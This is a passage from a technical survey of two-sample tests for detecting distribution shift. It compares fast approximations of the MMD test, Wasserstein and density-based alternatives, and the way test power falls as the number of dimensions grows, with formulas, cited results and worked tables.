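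The second result does not show how much data the test needs to detect a particular shift. To study that, statisticians ask how small a shift a test can reliably detect in the worst case over a class of distributions. They call a test minimax optimal if no test with the same false alarm rate can improve on that smallest shift by more than a constant factor. The number of features that guarantees optimality depends on how one measures the shift.

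One measure is the root of the integrated squared difference between the two densities. Suppose that the inputs are bounded and that the difference between the densities has smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has. Choi and Kim prove that the test is then optimal, with a suitable bandwidth, if D is at least a constant times

n^(2d/(4s + d)).

Here the dimension is in the exponent. With s = 2, the number of features grows as n^0.22 in one dimension, as n in eight dimensions and as n^1.6 in 32. For n = 1,000, n^1.6 is about 63,000, before multiplying by a constant that also depends on d. A test with this guarantee runs in less than quadratic time only if s is greater than d/4, which for a 3,072-coordinate image would mean more than 768 derivatives. The theorem gives a sufficient number of features, and fewer may be enough in practice.

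If we measure the shift by MMD itself, D = n features are enough in any dimension, but the test then takes on the order of n²d operations, the same as with the exact statistic. Dimension still matters indirectly, because a given shift can produce a smaller MMD in higher dimensions.

For some shifts, the number of features does not need to grow with n. Choi and Kim prove this for two normal distributions with the same covariance and different means. Moving a normal distribution changes its characteristic function at almost every frequency, so random frequencies are very unlikely to miss the shift. Because the number of features stays fixed as n grows, the test takes time proportional to n. That number still depends on the dimension, the covariance and the bandwidth.

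In Choi and Kim's simulations, 200 random features were enough to match the power of the exact test in most settings, including images of handwritten digits, but high-dimensional normal distributions needed 1,000. When the dimension rose and the sample size stayed fixed, the random-feature test lost power faster than an incomplete statistic did, which Choi and Kim attribute to a less accurate approximation of the kernel. When the sample size rose, the random-feature test matched the exact test sooner than the incomplete statistic did. An operator who chose the number of features, D, on low-dimensional inputs should therefore check it again before using it on higher-dimensional ones.

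Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur apply random features to a more elaborate statistic that accounts for the covariance of the kernel features as well as their means. The exact version takes time of order n³, so approximating it can save more time than approximating the ordinary MMD test. They prove that the approximate test is optimal with enough features, and that the number needed depends on how smooth the ratio between the distributions is and how quickly the variances of the kernel features fall from one direction to the next. In their experiments, the approximation slightly reduced power. They also describe the ordinary MMD test as not minimax optimal, whereas Choi and Kim describe it as optimal. These claims are compatible because they concern different classes of shifts and different ways of measuring them.

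### Landmarks and compression

Random frequencies take no account of where the data lie. The Nyström method instead selects ℓ of the pooled inputs, z₁, …, z_ℓ, as landmarks and describes every input by its similarity to them. If K_Z is the kernel matrix of the landmarks, each input x gets the vector

v(x) = K_Z^(−1/2) [k(z₁, x), …, k(z_ℓ, x)].

The estimate of MMD is the distance between the average vectors of the reference and recent samples. The method projects both mean embeddings onto the space spanned by the landmarks' features. Every input still contributes to the averages.

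Kernel evaluations and shuffles together take on the order of nℓ(d + B) operations, and constructing the vectors adds nℓ² + ℓ³. In their main comparisons, Chatalic and colleagues set ℓ to the square root of the pooled sample size. With 1,000 inputs per sample, that would mean 45 landmarks and 90,000 kernel values instead of 2 million.

The landmarks must come from the pooled data. Drawing them separately from the reference and recent samples would make the choice depend on the labels that the permutation test shuffles, and the proof of an exact false alarm rate would no longer apply. Chatalic and colleagues also favour inputs with high leverage scores, which measure how much an input adds to what the others already represent.

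They prove that the test reaches the optimal rate, when the shift is measured by MMD, if the number of landmarks is of order n^γ log n. The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the variance of the kernel features falls across directions. The variance along the i-th direction must be at most a constant times i^(−1/γ). If a few directions contain nearly all the variance, γ is small and a few landmarks are enough.

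The input dimension d can affect this condition only through γ. For data spread throughout a bounded region, a Matérn kernel (a common alternative to the Gaussian) with smoothness parameter ν has γ = d/(2ν + d). With ν = 1.5, γ rises from 0.5 in three dimensions to 0.91 in 32, which removes most of the saving. Real inputs often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which should make γ smaller.

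Chatalic and colleagues tested the method on simulated normal data with 3 coordinates and on two particle-physics datasets with 8 and 14. It had about the same power as random Fourier features for the same computing time. Where they could also run the exact test, the approximation lost no visible power. These dimensions are small, so the experiments do not show how many landmarks a test on raw images would need.

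Compression methods replace each sample with a small subset whose mean embedding is close to that of the full sample, then compute MMD on the subsets. One such method, Compress-then-test, provably reaches the optimal rate in less than quadratic time, although Choi and Kim note that the guarantee requires specific assumptions about the distributions. In experiments by Chatalic and colleagues, it was less powerful than the Nyström test for the same computing time. It also shuffles compressed batches of inputs, whereas the Nyström test can shuffle inputs individually.

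### Tests without permutations

Getting the threshold from a formula instead of from shuffles reduces the number of steps from n²(d + B) to n²d. In the example with 1,000 inputs per sample and 1,000 shuffles, this saves 97% of the steps at 32 coordinates but only 25% at 3,072. The operator loses the permutation test's guarantee, which holds at every sample size, and relies instead on an approximation for large samples.

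One option is to set the test's threshold from the normal distribution that the MMD statistic approaches when sample size and dimension grow together. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) compares such a test with one that uses 300 permutations. The normal-based test was much faster and lost no power in simulations, but its false alarm rate was slightly off.

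The cross-MMD test splits each sample in half. In each half, it computes the difference between the two samples' mean embeddings. It then takes the inner product of the two differences and divides by an estimate of its standard deviation. The result is approximately standard normal when nothing has changed, so the test needs no permutations. Chaibub Neto compared the energy-distance version with a permutation test that stored its distances and reused them. The permutation test had more power in all three sets of experiments, including those with 200 to 2,000 coordinates, and took only slightly longer. Much of the speed advantage usually claimed for avoiding permutations comes from comparisons with programs that recalculate every distance for each permutation.

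The martingale kernel test, from October 2025, avoids splitting the samples. Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025), in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, match each reference input xᵢ with a recent input x′ᵢ and go through the pairs in order. For pairs i and j, let

h(i, j) = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) − k(xⱼ, x′ᵢ).

Each pair from the second onwards gets a score that compares it with all the earlier pairs:

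rᵢ = (1/i) × [h(i, 1) + … + h(i, i − 1)].

The earlier pairs give an estimate of the witness function, and rᵢ measures how far the new pair differs in the same direction. If P = Q, the expected value of rᵢ is zero whatever the earlier pairs were. Sums with this property are called martingales, and a version of the central limit theorem applies to them. The test statistic

η = Σ rᵢ / √(Σ rᵢ²)

is therefore approximately standard normal for large n. At α = 0.05, the test reports a shift if η exceeds 1.645.

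The test takes on the order of n²d operations and needs no shuffles. Chatterjee and Ramdas prove that its power against any fixed shift tends to 1 as n grows. With 200 inputs per sample, η closely followed the normal curve at dimensions from 10 to 500. In simulations with up to 100 coordinates, the test had slightly less power than the full test with 200 permutations and clearly more than the linear-time and block tests. Reordering the inputs changes the result, because the scores compare each pair with those before it.

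The theory does not cover the median heuristic, the usual way to choose the bandwidth, because it allows the kernel to depend on the sample size but not on the data. The normal approximation was still accurate in experiments that used the heuristic. It is also not known whether the test is minimax optimal. Chatterjee and Ramdas suggest combining the test with random features, landmarks or compression, which could reduce the quadratic running time as well as removing the shuffles, but they leave this to future work.

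## Why Wasserstein and density-based estimates become expensive

Wasserstein distance and density-based divergences are the main alternatives to MMD, but both have a reputation for being impractical in high dimensions, for different reasons. Density-based methods have to estimate how probability is distributed over a space whose volume grows exponentially with the dimension. The main problem with Wasserstein distance is that it needs many more samples to reach a given accuracy in high dimensions. It does not involve densities, and its running time on samples of a fixed size depends only weakly on the dimension.

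### Divergences that need a density

The best-known density-based measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] dx,

where p and q are the densities of P and Q. It averages, over inputs from P, the logarithm of how much more likely each input is under P than under Q. An operator who has only samples must first estimate the two densities or their ratio.

The simplest density estimate is a histogram. With ten bins per coordinate, it has 10 cells in one dimension, 1,000 in three, 10 billion in ten and 10^d in d dimensions. A program need not store them all, because 2n inputs occupy at most 2n cells. Finding the cell of every input takes only about 2n × d steps, fewer than the MMD test requires.

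Histogram estimates are difficult in high dimensions because almost every cell is empty. Suppose the reference and recent samples each contain 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the same ten-dimensional cube, which is divided into 10 billion equal cells. Each of the million reference–recent pairs shares a cell with probability 1 in 10 billion, so the chance that any pair does is about 1 in 10,000. The two histograms will almost certainly have no occupied cell in common, so the estimated divergence will be infinite, as it would be if P and Q did not overlap. Adding a small count to every cell makes the estimate finite, but its value then depends mainly on the count added.

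A kernel density estimate replaces the cells with a smooth bump around each input. Evaluating it at every input takes about n²d steps, much like the MMD test, but its accuracy still falls as the dimension grows. For a density with two derivatives, the typical error shrinks as n^(−2/(4+d)). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 300 inputs in one dimension, 10 million in ten and 10^52 in a hundred. The bumps must become narrower as the sample grows for the estimate to recover the density, and in high dimensions very few inputs then fall under each bump. MMD does not need to recover either density, so its bandwidth can stay fixed as the sample grows.

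### Wasserstein distance as a matching problem

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume at the lowest cost. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, introduce the Wasserstein distance through this problem, with P as the pile and Q as the ditch. A coupling is a plan that specifies how much probability moves from each point x to each point x′. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average distance that any coupling can achieve:

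W(P, Q) = min over couplings of [average of ‖x − x′‖].

When the reference and recent samples each contain n inputs, every input has probability 1/n. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, explain that the best transport plan can then be a one-to-one matching between the two samples. The Wasserstein distance can therefore be computed by finding the matching with the smallest average distance, without a density, bins or bandwidth. For the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3}, matching 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives an average distance of 2.

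If the second sample moves to {1000, 1001}, the Wasserstein distance rises to 1,000. The biased estimate of MMD with γ = 1 rises only from 1.08 to 1.27, because a Gaussian kernel treats all distant points as equally dissimilar. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two samples is infinite both before and after the move. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, cite as an advantage of Wasserstein distance that it generally stays finite when two distributions have no points in common.

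*The broken sample problem revisited* (2025) gives the running time as order n²d + n³. The first term is for computing the distances between the samples, which the MMD test also needs, and the second is for finding the best matching. Panaretos and Zemel give n³ log n as the worst case for the best exact solvers and call it prohibitive. In both estimates, the solver's running time doesn't depend on the dimension d, because the solver works on precomputed distances.

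A permutation test makes the matching take much longer, because a Wasserstein test must solve a new matching problem after each shuffle, whereas the MMD test only has to add up stored similarities. With 1,000 inputs per sample and 1,000 shuffles, the matchings take about a trillion steps, ignoring the logarithm, compared with 2 billion for the MMD shuffles. For a fixed sample size, though, the Wasserstein test's running time is less sensitive to dimension. Going from 32 coordinates to 3,072 adds about 0.6% to its total here, but nearly quadruples the MMD test's total.

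### Why accuracy takes so many samples

Dimension mainly affects how accurately Wasserstein distance can be estimated. Weed and Bach review results by Richard Dudley from the 1960s on the Wasserstein distance between a distribution and a sample of n inputs from it. If the distribution has a density on a bounded region in d > 2 dimensions, this distance shrinks as n^(−1/d), and no faster.

A covering argument shows why. Suppose that reference and new inputs are both uniform over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Small cubes with sides of length 2ε, one centered on each of the n reference inputs, together cover a volume of at most n(2ε)^d. If that is no more than one half, a new input has at least an even chance of landing outside all of them, and any matching must then move it more than ε. The average matched distance is therefore at least ε/2, even though both samples come from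 the same distribution.

Setting n(2ε)^d equal to one half gives

ε = ½ (2n)^(−1/d).

In ten dimensions, ε is 0.23 for 1,000 inputs and 0.12 for a million, so a thousand times as much data only halves it. Choosing the reference inputs more cleverly would not help much, because the same argument applies to any n points.

Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) is also the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, among all functions with a slope of at most 1. One such function is the distance from x to the nearest reference input. It is zero at every reference input and averages at least ε/2 on new ones, so it separates two samples even when they come from the same distribution. MMD also takes a maximum over functions, but it restricts them more, to those with length at most 1 in the kernel's function space. A function with a separate dip at each of n points has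 a large length in that space, and scaling it down to length 1 makes the dips very shallow.

For a single function f chosen in advance, the mean squared error of its sample average is the variance of f divided by the sample size n, in any dimension. Iyer and Venkatraman (2025) start from this fact in *Convergence of Empirical Measures for I.I.D. Samples* and suggest that a measure of distance, such as MMD, may have to discount fine detail to keep this advantage.

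### The cost of an error of 0.1

The two rates lead to very different sample sizes. The table ignores constants and assumes inputs with ten coordinates.

| | MMD | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Error with n inputs per sample | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/10) |
| Inputs needed for an error of 0.1 | 100 | 10 billion |
| Steps for the distances | 200,000 | 10^21 |
| Steps for one exact matching | none | 10^30 |

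On a machine that performs a trillion steps per second, the matching would take about 30 billion years. A faster solver would not make it practical, because computing the distances alone would take about 30 years. The MMD calculation would finish in well under a second, even with 1,000 shuffles.

An error of 0.1 is not directly comparable between the two columns, because Wasserstein distance has the units of the inputs, whereas MMD with a Gaussian kernel has no units and cannot exceed √2. For example, if a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions shifts by a distance of 1, the Wasserstein distance is exactly 1, while MMD is about 0.17 with γ² set to twice the dimension, roughly the median heuristic's choice. An error of 0.1 is then a tenth of the Wasserstein distance but more than half of the MMD. Reducing the MMD error to a tenth of the MMD would take about 3,600 inputs instead of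 100. That is still far fewer than the 10 billion for Wasserstein distance, but the ratio between the two sample sizes depends on the shift and the bandwidth.

### When the data have fewer dimensions than coordinates

The rate n^(−1/d) applies when inputs spread out in every direction. Photographs of one object from different angles may have millions of coordinates but vary in only a few ways. Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on an intrinsic dimension. To define it, they count the small balls needed to cover nearly all of the distribution and measure how quickly that count grows as the balls shrink. If inputs lie on a smooth four-dimensional surface, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 inputs, however many coordinates each has. One matching then takes about a trillion steps, which is feasible.

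Real data usually contain noise in every coordinate, so their intrinsic dimension depends on the scale. At distances much larger than the noise, they can look four-dimensional, but at smaller distances they fill the whole space. Weed and Bach prove that the error can fall quickly at small sample sizes and much more slowly as the sample grows. Distributions on a finite set of points are another exception, with an error of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension.

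An operator cannot choose the intrinsic dimension of the data. Several modified distances are easier to estimate without relying on that dimension being low, although each measures something slightly different from the Wasserstein distance.

### Entropic, sliced and projected versions

Entropic Wasserstein distance adds a penalty to the matching problem. If Γ_ij is the probability moved from reference input i to recent input j, the program minimizes

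Σ Γ_ij ‖xᵢ − x′ⱼ‖ + κ Σ Γ_ij log Γ_ij.

The second term favours plans that spread probability over many pairs. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves the problem by starting from the table exp(−‖xᵢ − x′ⱼ‖/κ). It alternately rescales each row and each column to sum to 1/n until all the sums are nearly correct. Each pass takes about n² steps, so Panaretos and Zemel give the complexity as n² instead of n³ log n, although smaller values of κ need more passes.

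The resulting plan is blurred because it moves some probability from every reference input to every recent input. At a fixed κ, the sampling error falls as n^(−1/2), but known bounds on that error grow rapidly as κ shrinks, especially in high dimensions. The operator therefore has to choose between a close approximation to the Wasserstein distance and a small sampling error.

As κ grows, the transport plan becomes almost uniform, and its cost approaches the average distance between a reference input and a recent one. If half of the corresponding cost within each sample is subtracted, the result approaches half the energy distance, which equals MMD² for the distance-based kernel. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) uses a smoothed Wasserstein distance to connect Wasserstein tests with energy distance and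 MMD tests.

Sliced Wasserstein distance reduces the problem to one dimension. The program draws L random directions, projects every input onto each one, and averages the one-dimensional Wasserstein distances. In one dimension, the best matching pairs the two samples' values in order from smallest to largest, so the program can sort each sample instead of running a matching algorithm.

Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, combine this distance with a permutation test. For two samples of n inputs and B shuffles, the running time is of order

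2nL(d + log 2n + B).

With L = n, this is almost the same as the 2n²(d + B) of the MMD test. For bounded inputs, Tran and Schreuder prove that the test reliably detects shifts whose sliced distance is at least a constant times n^(−1/2), if L grows in proportion to n. No test can improve on this rate. The constant does not contain d directly, but it depends on the diameter of the region containing the data, which is √d for a unit cube.

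The guarantee applies to the sliced distance, which can be much smaller than the full distance. A random direction captures only about 1/√d of a shift in the mean, or 13% in 60 dimensions. In Tran and Schreuder's experiments with 60-dimensional normal data, the sliced test had less power against a shift in the mean than MMD tests with linear, Gaussian and Laplace kernels. Adding directions increased its power but also its computing time.

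The sliced test did better in other cases. Tran and Schreuder compared points on the surface of a five-dimensional sphere with points spread throughout the ball. An MMD test with a Laplace kernel had the most power, but the sliced test clearly beat one with a Gaussian kernel. They think the median heuristic made the Gaussian kernel too smooth to detect the sharp difference in distance from the centre. When two of 60 coordinates changed variance, the sliced test was about as powerful as both MMD tests. The sliced test does not need a bandwidth, so its performance depends less on tuning.

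Instead of using random directions, projected Wasserstein distance searches for a k-dimensional projection that maximizes the Wasserstein distance between the samples, often with k as small as 3. This works well if a few directions contain most of the difference, but the search can also find differences that exist only by chance. With many more coordinates than inputs, some direction will usually separate any two samples perfectly. A permutation test accounts for this if it repeats the search after every shuffle, which adds computing time.

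### From estimation error to power

A slowly converging estimate does not by itself make a test weak. With 1,000 inputs per sample in the ten-dimensional cube, the average matched distance is at least 0.117 even when nothing has changed and the true distance is zero. Shuffling the pooled inputs produces samples with the same upward bias, so the permutation threshold includes it. Maillard and Saumard (2026) point out in *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* that the permutation test's guarantee on false alarms still holds.

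Power depends on how much a shift raises the average matched distance relative to the random variation in that average. Replacing one input changes the average by at most D/n, where D is the largest possible distance between two inputs. The average therefore varies by only about D/√n around its expected value, regardless of the dimension. A large bias need not reduce power if it is nearly the same for every shuffle.

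A shift can still leave the distance between matched inputs almost unchanged. Suppose matched inputs start 1 apart, and a shift moves every recent input by 0.1 at right angles to the line joining it to its match. The distance rises only to √1.01, or about 1.005. In high dimensions, most of these lines are nearly at right angles to any given shift, so a shift much smaller than the usual matched distance may add very little to the statistic.

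Maillard and Saumard prove power guarantees that reflect this difficulty. For bounded inputs in three or more dimensions, the permutation test reliably detects a shift if the true Wasserstein distance exceeds a constant times n^(−1/d), plus smaller terms. The rate improves to n^(−1/2) in one dimension, and when the data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, it depends on the dimension of that subspace. The corresponding rate for the MMD test is n^(−1/2) in any dimension, with the shift measured by MMD. These are sufficient conditions, so a test may also detect smaller shifts.

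Testing can be easier than estimation. Tran and Schreuder cite results in which the smallest Wasserstein distance that the best test can reliably detect shrinks as n^(−c/d), with c greater than 1. If c were 1.5 and we again ignore constants, detecting a distance of 0.1 in ten dimensions would take about 5 million inputs, while estimating the distance to within 0.1 would take 10 billion. The number of inputs needed for testing still grows exponentially with the dimension.

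### A neural Wasserstein test compared with MMD

Hu and Lin (2026) developed a projected test in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* and compared it with MMD in up to 500 dimensions. Their test splits each sample in half. On one half, it searches for projections onto 1, 5 and 10 dimensions, with three strengths of a penalty that favours projections using few coordinates. For each of the nine combinations, it trains a neural network to give high values to projected inputs from one sample and low values to those from the other. On the unused half, it compares each network's average outputs for the two samples. It then compares the largest of the nine standardized differences with a threshold based on the normal distribution, instead of using permutations.

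The comparison used 250 inputs per sample, a false alarm rate of 5% and 500 repetitions. The MMD test had a Gaussian kernel, the median heuristic and a permutation threshold. Hu and Lin simulated four kinds of change and kept the size of each fixed as they added coordinates:

- The mean moved by 0.64 in the first coordinate and by rapidly decreasing amounts in the others.
- The variance rose from 1 to 7.4 in the first coordinate, again with rapidly decreasing changes in the others.
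- Five coordinates changed from a mixture of two normal distributions to a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance.
- The dependence among 60 coordinates changed, while each coordinate kept its own distribution.

Each cell in the table gives the power at 60, 200 and 500 dimensions, in that order.

| Change | Neural Wasserstein | MMD | Projected Wasserstein, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
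| Mean | 91%, 83%, 68% | 91%, 61%, 34% | 69%, 38%, 14% |
| Variance | 100%, 100%, 100% | 96%, 14%, 7% | 100%, 96%, 50% |
| Shape of five coordinates | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 14%, 8% | 100%, 29%, 12% |
| Dependence | 100%, 100%, 100% | 94%, 5%, 5% | 100%, 99%, 14% |

At 60 dimensions, MMD had at least 91% power against every change. At 500 dimensions, its power against the last three changes was barely above its false-alarm rate. The neural test lost power only against the shift in the mean. These results contradict any general claim that Wasserstein methods fail in high dimensions while MMD does not.

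Hu and Lin did not test the full, unprojected Wasserstein distance, so their results do not show that the distance itself is better. The ordinary projected test also lost much of its power. At 500 dimensions, a kernel-based test that learns a witness function from half of the data had 97% power against the change in shape and 98% against the change in dependence, but less than 20% against the changes in mean and variance. Searching for an informative function or projection seems to have mattered more than whether the test used a kernel or a transport distance.

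The simulated changes also suited the neural test. Three of the four were concentrated in a few coordinates, which the test's penalty favours. Hu and Lin argue that real differences in high dimensions often have this structure. A small change spread evenly over all 500 coordinates would be much harder for the search to find.

Splitting the data leaves only 125 inputs per sample for the final comparison, and a different random split can change the result. Hu and Lin recommend combining the p-values from 5 to 10 splits, which requires repeating the training for each one. The normal threshold also lacks the exact guarantee of a permutation test.

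Hu and Lin also tried limiting the number of non-zero entries in the projection instead of penalizing their total size. Against the same shift in the mean at 500 dimensions, this version had 93% power, compared with 68% for the first version and 34% for MMD.

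## Why power falls with dimension, and which shifts are missed first

An MMD test can have less power on 10,000 coordinates than on ten, even though the bound on the error of the MMD estimate does not contain the dimension. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) showed that adding coordinates can shrink the true MMD until it is too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

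If a normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions moves by one standard deviation, the MMD between the original and shifted distributions is only about 0.006 with a well-chosen bandwidth. An estimator that always returned zero would be off by only about 0.006, but it would never detect the shift.

For MMD, testing is harder than estimation. Reddi and colleagues suspect that a familiar example has misled people into thinking testing is generally easier. In that example, deciding whether the mean of a multivariate normal distribution is zero takes less data than estimating the mean.

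### Adding coordinates without adding evidence

To measure the effect of dimension, an experimenter has to add coordinates without making the shift easier to detect. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution and Q is the same distribution with its mean moved. If the mean of Q is 1 in one dimension, then in d dimensions it could be (1, 0, …, 0), which keeps the length of the shift at 1, or (1, 1, …, 1), which increases it to √d.

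Gretton and colleagues used the mean (1, 1, …, 1) in one experiment, and power fell very slowly with dimension. Another 2012 paper, also co-written by Gretton, used (1, 0, …, 0), and power fell fast. Reddi and colleagues point out that neither paper justified its choice of mean, although that choice largely determines the result.

They propose holding the Kullback–Leibler divergence fixed as d grows, and call such shifts fair alternatives. The divergence limits how well any test can tell two distributions apart, even a test that knows both of them exactly. For two normal distributions with covariance σ²I (independent coordinates, each with variance σ²) and means that differ by a vector δ, it is

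KL = ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) = Ψ²/2,

where Ψ = ‖δ‖/σ is the signal-to-noise ratio. (*Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* gives the divergence as Ψ², which is twice the correct value, but its results do not depend on this.) A fair comparison therefore keeps Ψ fixed. Moving the mean to (1, 0, …, 0) does so, while moving it to (1, 1, …, 1) raises the divergence from 0.5 in one dimension to d/2 in d dimensions.

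Reddi and colleagues tested fair shifts in the mean with bandwidths from 1 to d, and power fell with dimension at every bandwidth. They found the same when the variance of a single coordinate rose from 1 to 4.

### Signal and noise for two normal distributions

A short calculation shows where the power goes. MMD² equals A + B − 2C, where A and B are the average similarities within each distribution and C is the average similarity between them. The difference between two independent inputs from the same distribution is normal, with mean 0 and variance 2σ² in each coordinate. Averaging the Gaussian kernel over this difference gives a factor of (1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(−1/2) for each coordinate, so

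A = B = (1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(−d/2).

For two inputs from different distributions, the difference has mean δ, which lowers the average similarity to

C = A exp(−‖δ‖²/(2γ² + 4σ²)).

Combining the three terms gives

MMD² = 2(1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(−d/2) [1 − exp(−‖δ‖²/(2γ² + 4σ²))].

Now set γ² = σ²d, which makes MMD² close to its largest possible value and is half the γ² that the median heuristic chooses. The factor before the bracket approaches 2/e as d grows. The exponent is small, so the bracket is approximately Ψ²/(2d + 4), and

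MMD² ≈ Ψ²/[e(d + 2)].

The signal therefore shrinks like 1/d. For Ψ = 1, it is about 0.03 in ten dimensions and 0.00004 in 10,000.

The noise shrinks too, but only like 1/√d. The squared distance between two inputs depends on the length of each, measured from the mean, and on their inner product. In high dimensions, the contributions of the lengths almost cancel when the test subtracts the between-sample average from the within-sample averages, so the noise in MMD² comes mainly from the inner products. An inner product typically has size σ²√d, and the kernel turns it into a fluctuation of about 1/(e√d). Averaging over all pairs leaves MMD²_u with a standard deviation of about √8/(en√d) when nothing has changed. Dividing the signal by the noise gives

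signal/noise ≈ nΨ²/√(8d).

With Ψ = 1 and 100 inputs per sample, the shift raises the statistic by 3.5 standard deviations in 100 dimensions, 1.1 in 1,000 and 0.35 in 10,000.

The bandwidth cancels out of this ratio. Making γ ten times as large would cut MMD² by a factor of about 37, but it would cut the noise by nearly the same factor, so power would hardly change. The size of MMD² alone is therefore a poor guide for choosing the bandwidth.

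Too small a bandwidth reduces power. With γ = σ in 100 dimensions, the first factor in the formula is 3^(−50), or about 10^(−24). The noise shrinks by much less, so with 100 inputs per sample and Ψ = 1, the signal is less than one hundred-thousandth of a standard deviation.

The median heuristic can give too small a bandwidth when it uses a different distance from the kernel. Reddi and colleagues analysed a Laplace kernel that depends on the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, which grows in proportion to the dimension d. They set the bandwidth using the median straight-line distance, which grows like √d. MMD² then fell exponentially with √d, and bandwidths of d or d² gave more power. The median of the summed absolute differences would also have grown in proportion to d.

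### How much data constant power requires

*Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* proves a formula for the power of the MMD test against a shift in the mean. With covariance σ²I, it is

power ≈ Φ( −z √[d/(d + nΨ²)] + Ψ²/√(8d/n² + 8Ψ²/n) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and z is the normal threshold, 1.645 for α = 0.05. The term 8d/n² is the noise that is present without any change, and 8Ψ²/n is extra noise that the shift itself creates. For Ψ = 1 and α = 0.05, the formula gives these values:

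| Dimension d | Power with 100 inputs per sample | Inputs per sample for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 30 |
| 100 | 91% | 78 |
| 1,000 | 31% | 231 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 712 |

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The two distributions differ only in their means and share a covariance matrix.
- Each input is a linear combination of variables that have at least eight finite moments and behave as if independent in moments up to the eighth.
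- No small group of directions dominates the variance, and the distances between inputs cluster tightly around their average.
- The shift is small, in the sense that Ψ² grows more slowly than √d.
- The sample size grows more slowly than d^1.5, even in the most favourable case.
- The bandwidth grows faster than the one the median heuristic chooses.

The first row of the table is therefore an extrapolation, since 10^1.5 is only 32. The median heuristic also falls just outside the last condition, because a term that the proof discards is not negligible at that bandwidth. Simulations suggest that the formula still works. In 40 to 200 dimensions, with as many inputs per sample as coordinates, the MMD test had practically the same power at the median heuristic's bandwidth as at a larger one. Results were similar for normal, Laplace, beta and mixture distributions.

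Correlation between coordinates adds noise, so for a general covariance matrix Σ, d in the formula becomes the sum of the squared entries of Σ, after scaling each variance to 1. If neighbouring coordinates have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, this sum is about 1.67d, and the test needs about 29% more data to detect a small shift of the same length. Changes in overall brightness move all the pixels of an image together, which can violate the third assumption, so the formula may not apply to raw photographs.

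For a weak shift, the second term in the formula reduces to nΨ²/√(8d). Reaching 80% power requires this ratio to be about 2.49, so

n ≈ 7√d/Ψ².

A hundred times as many coordinates thus require ten times as much data. Halving the shift requires four times as much.

Since the MMD test computes distances in about 2n²d steps, holding the power constant makes that work grow like

2n²d ≈ 99d²/Ψ⁴.

Going from 100 to 10,000 dimensions multiplies the work of computing distances by 100 if the sample size stays fixed, and by about 8,300 if the operator collects enough data to keep 80% power in the example above. A permutation test with B shuffles adds about 99Bd/Ψ⁴ steps, so total work grows like d² once the dimension d is well above B.

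At equal power, neither the linear-time test nor block statistics save any computing. For weak shifts, the linear-time test needs about 49d/Ψ⁴ inputs per sample, or roughly half a million in 10,000 dimensions when Ψ = 1.

All these figures assume that added coordinates carry no further evidence of the shift. Power stays roughly constant if Ψ² grows in proportion to √d, and rises if Ψ² grows faster. Suppose a new scanner brightens every pixel by a tenth of a standard deviation and the pixels are independent. With 100 images per sample, the power is 91% for 100 pixels and practically 100% for 10,000. If a smudge on the lens affects the same few pixels however many others the image has, power falls as in the table. Enlarging an image by replacing each pixel with four copies doesn't change the power, because every distance doubles and so does the median heuristic's bandwidth.

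### What any test could achieve

The kernel does not cause the loss of power against a shift in the mean. Suppose both distributions are normal with covariance σ²I and the operator does not know the direction of the shift. All the useful information is in the difference between the two sample means. Dividing each coordinate of this difference by its standard deviation, σ√(2/n), gives d independent normal variables with variance 1.

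With no reason to favour any direction, a natural statistic is the squared length of that vector. When nothing has changed, the squared length has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). A shift raises its mean by nΨ²/2. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

(nΨ²/2)/√(2d) = nΨ²/√(8d),

exactly as for MMD.

*Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* proves a limit on the power that any test with a given false alarm rate can guarantee against mean shifts in every direction. The MMD test, energy distance and a test designed only for differences in means all reach this limit, including the constant factor in its formula. An operator who chooses MMD because it can also detect other kinds of change therefore loses no guaranteed power, asymptotically, when the change is in the mean.

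An operator who knew the direction of the shift could project every input onto it and run a one-dimensional test. With known variance and Ψ = 1, this test would need about 13 inputs per sample for 80% power in any dimension, compared with 712 for MMD in 10,000 dimensions. The fair comparison holds fixed the evidence available to someone who knows P and Q, so the fall in power shows how much is lost by not knowing which direction to check.

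It also helps to know that the entire shift is in one coordinate out of 10,000, even if the operator does not know which. Testing each coordinate separately with a Bonferroni correction requires a difference of 4.56 standard errors. With 100 inputs per sample and Ψ = 1, the expected difference in the shifted coordinate is 7.07 standard errors, so the separate tests have about 99% power, compared with 10% for MMD.

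If the same shift is spread evenly over all 10,000 coordinates, each moves by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The separate tests detect it about 5% of the time, which is no better than their false alarm rate, while MMD has 10% power. MMD has the same power in every direction, and another test can have more power in some directions only by having less in others.

### Changes in variance and correlation

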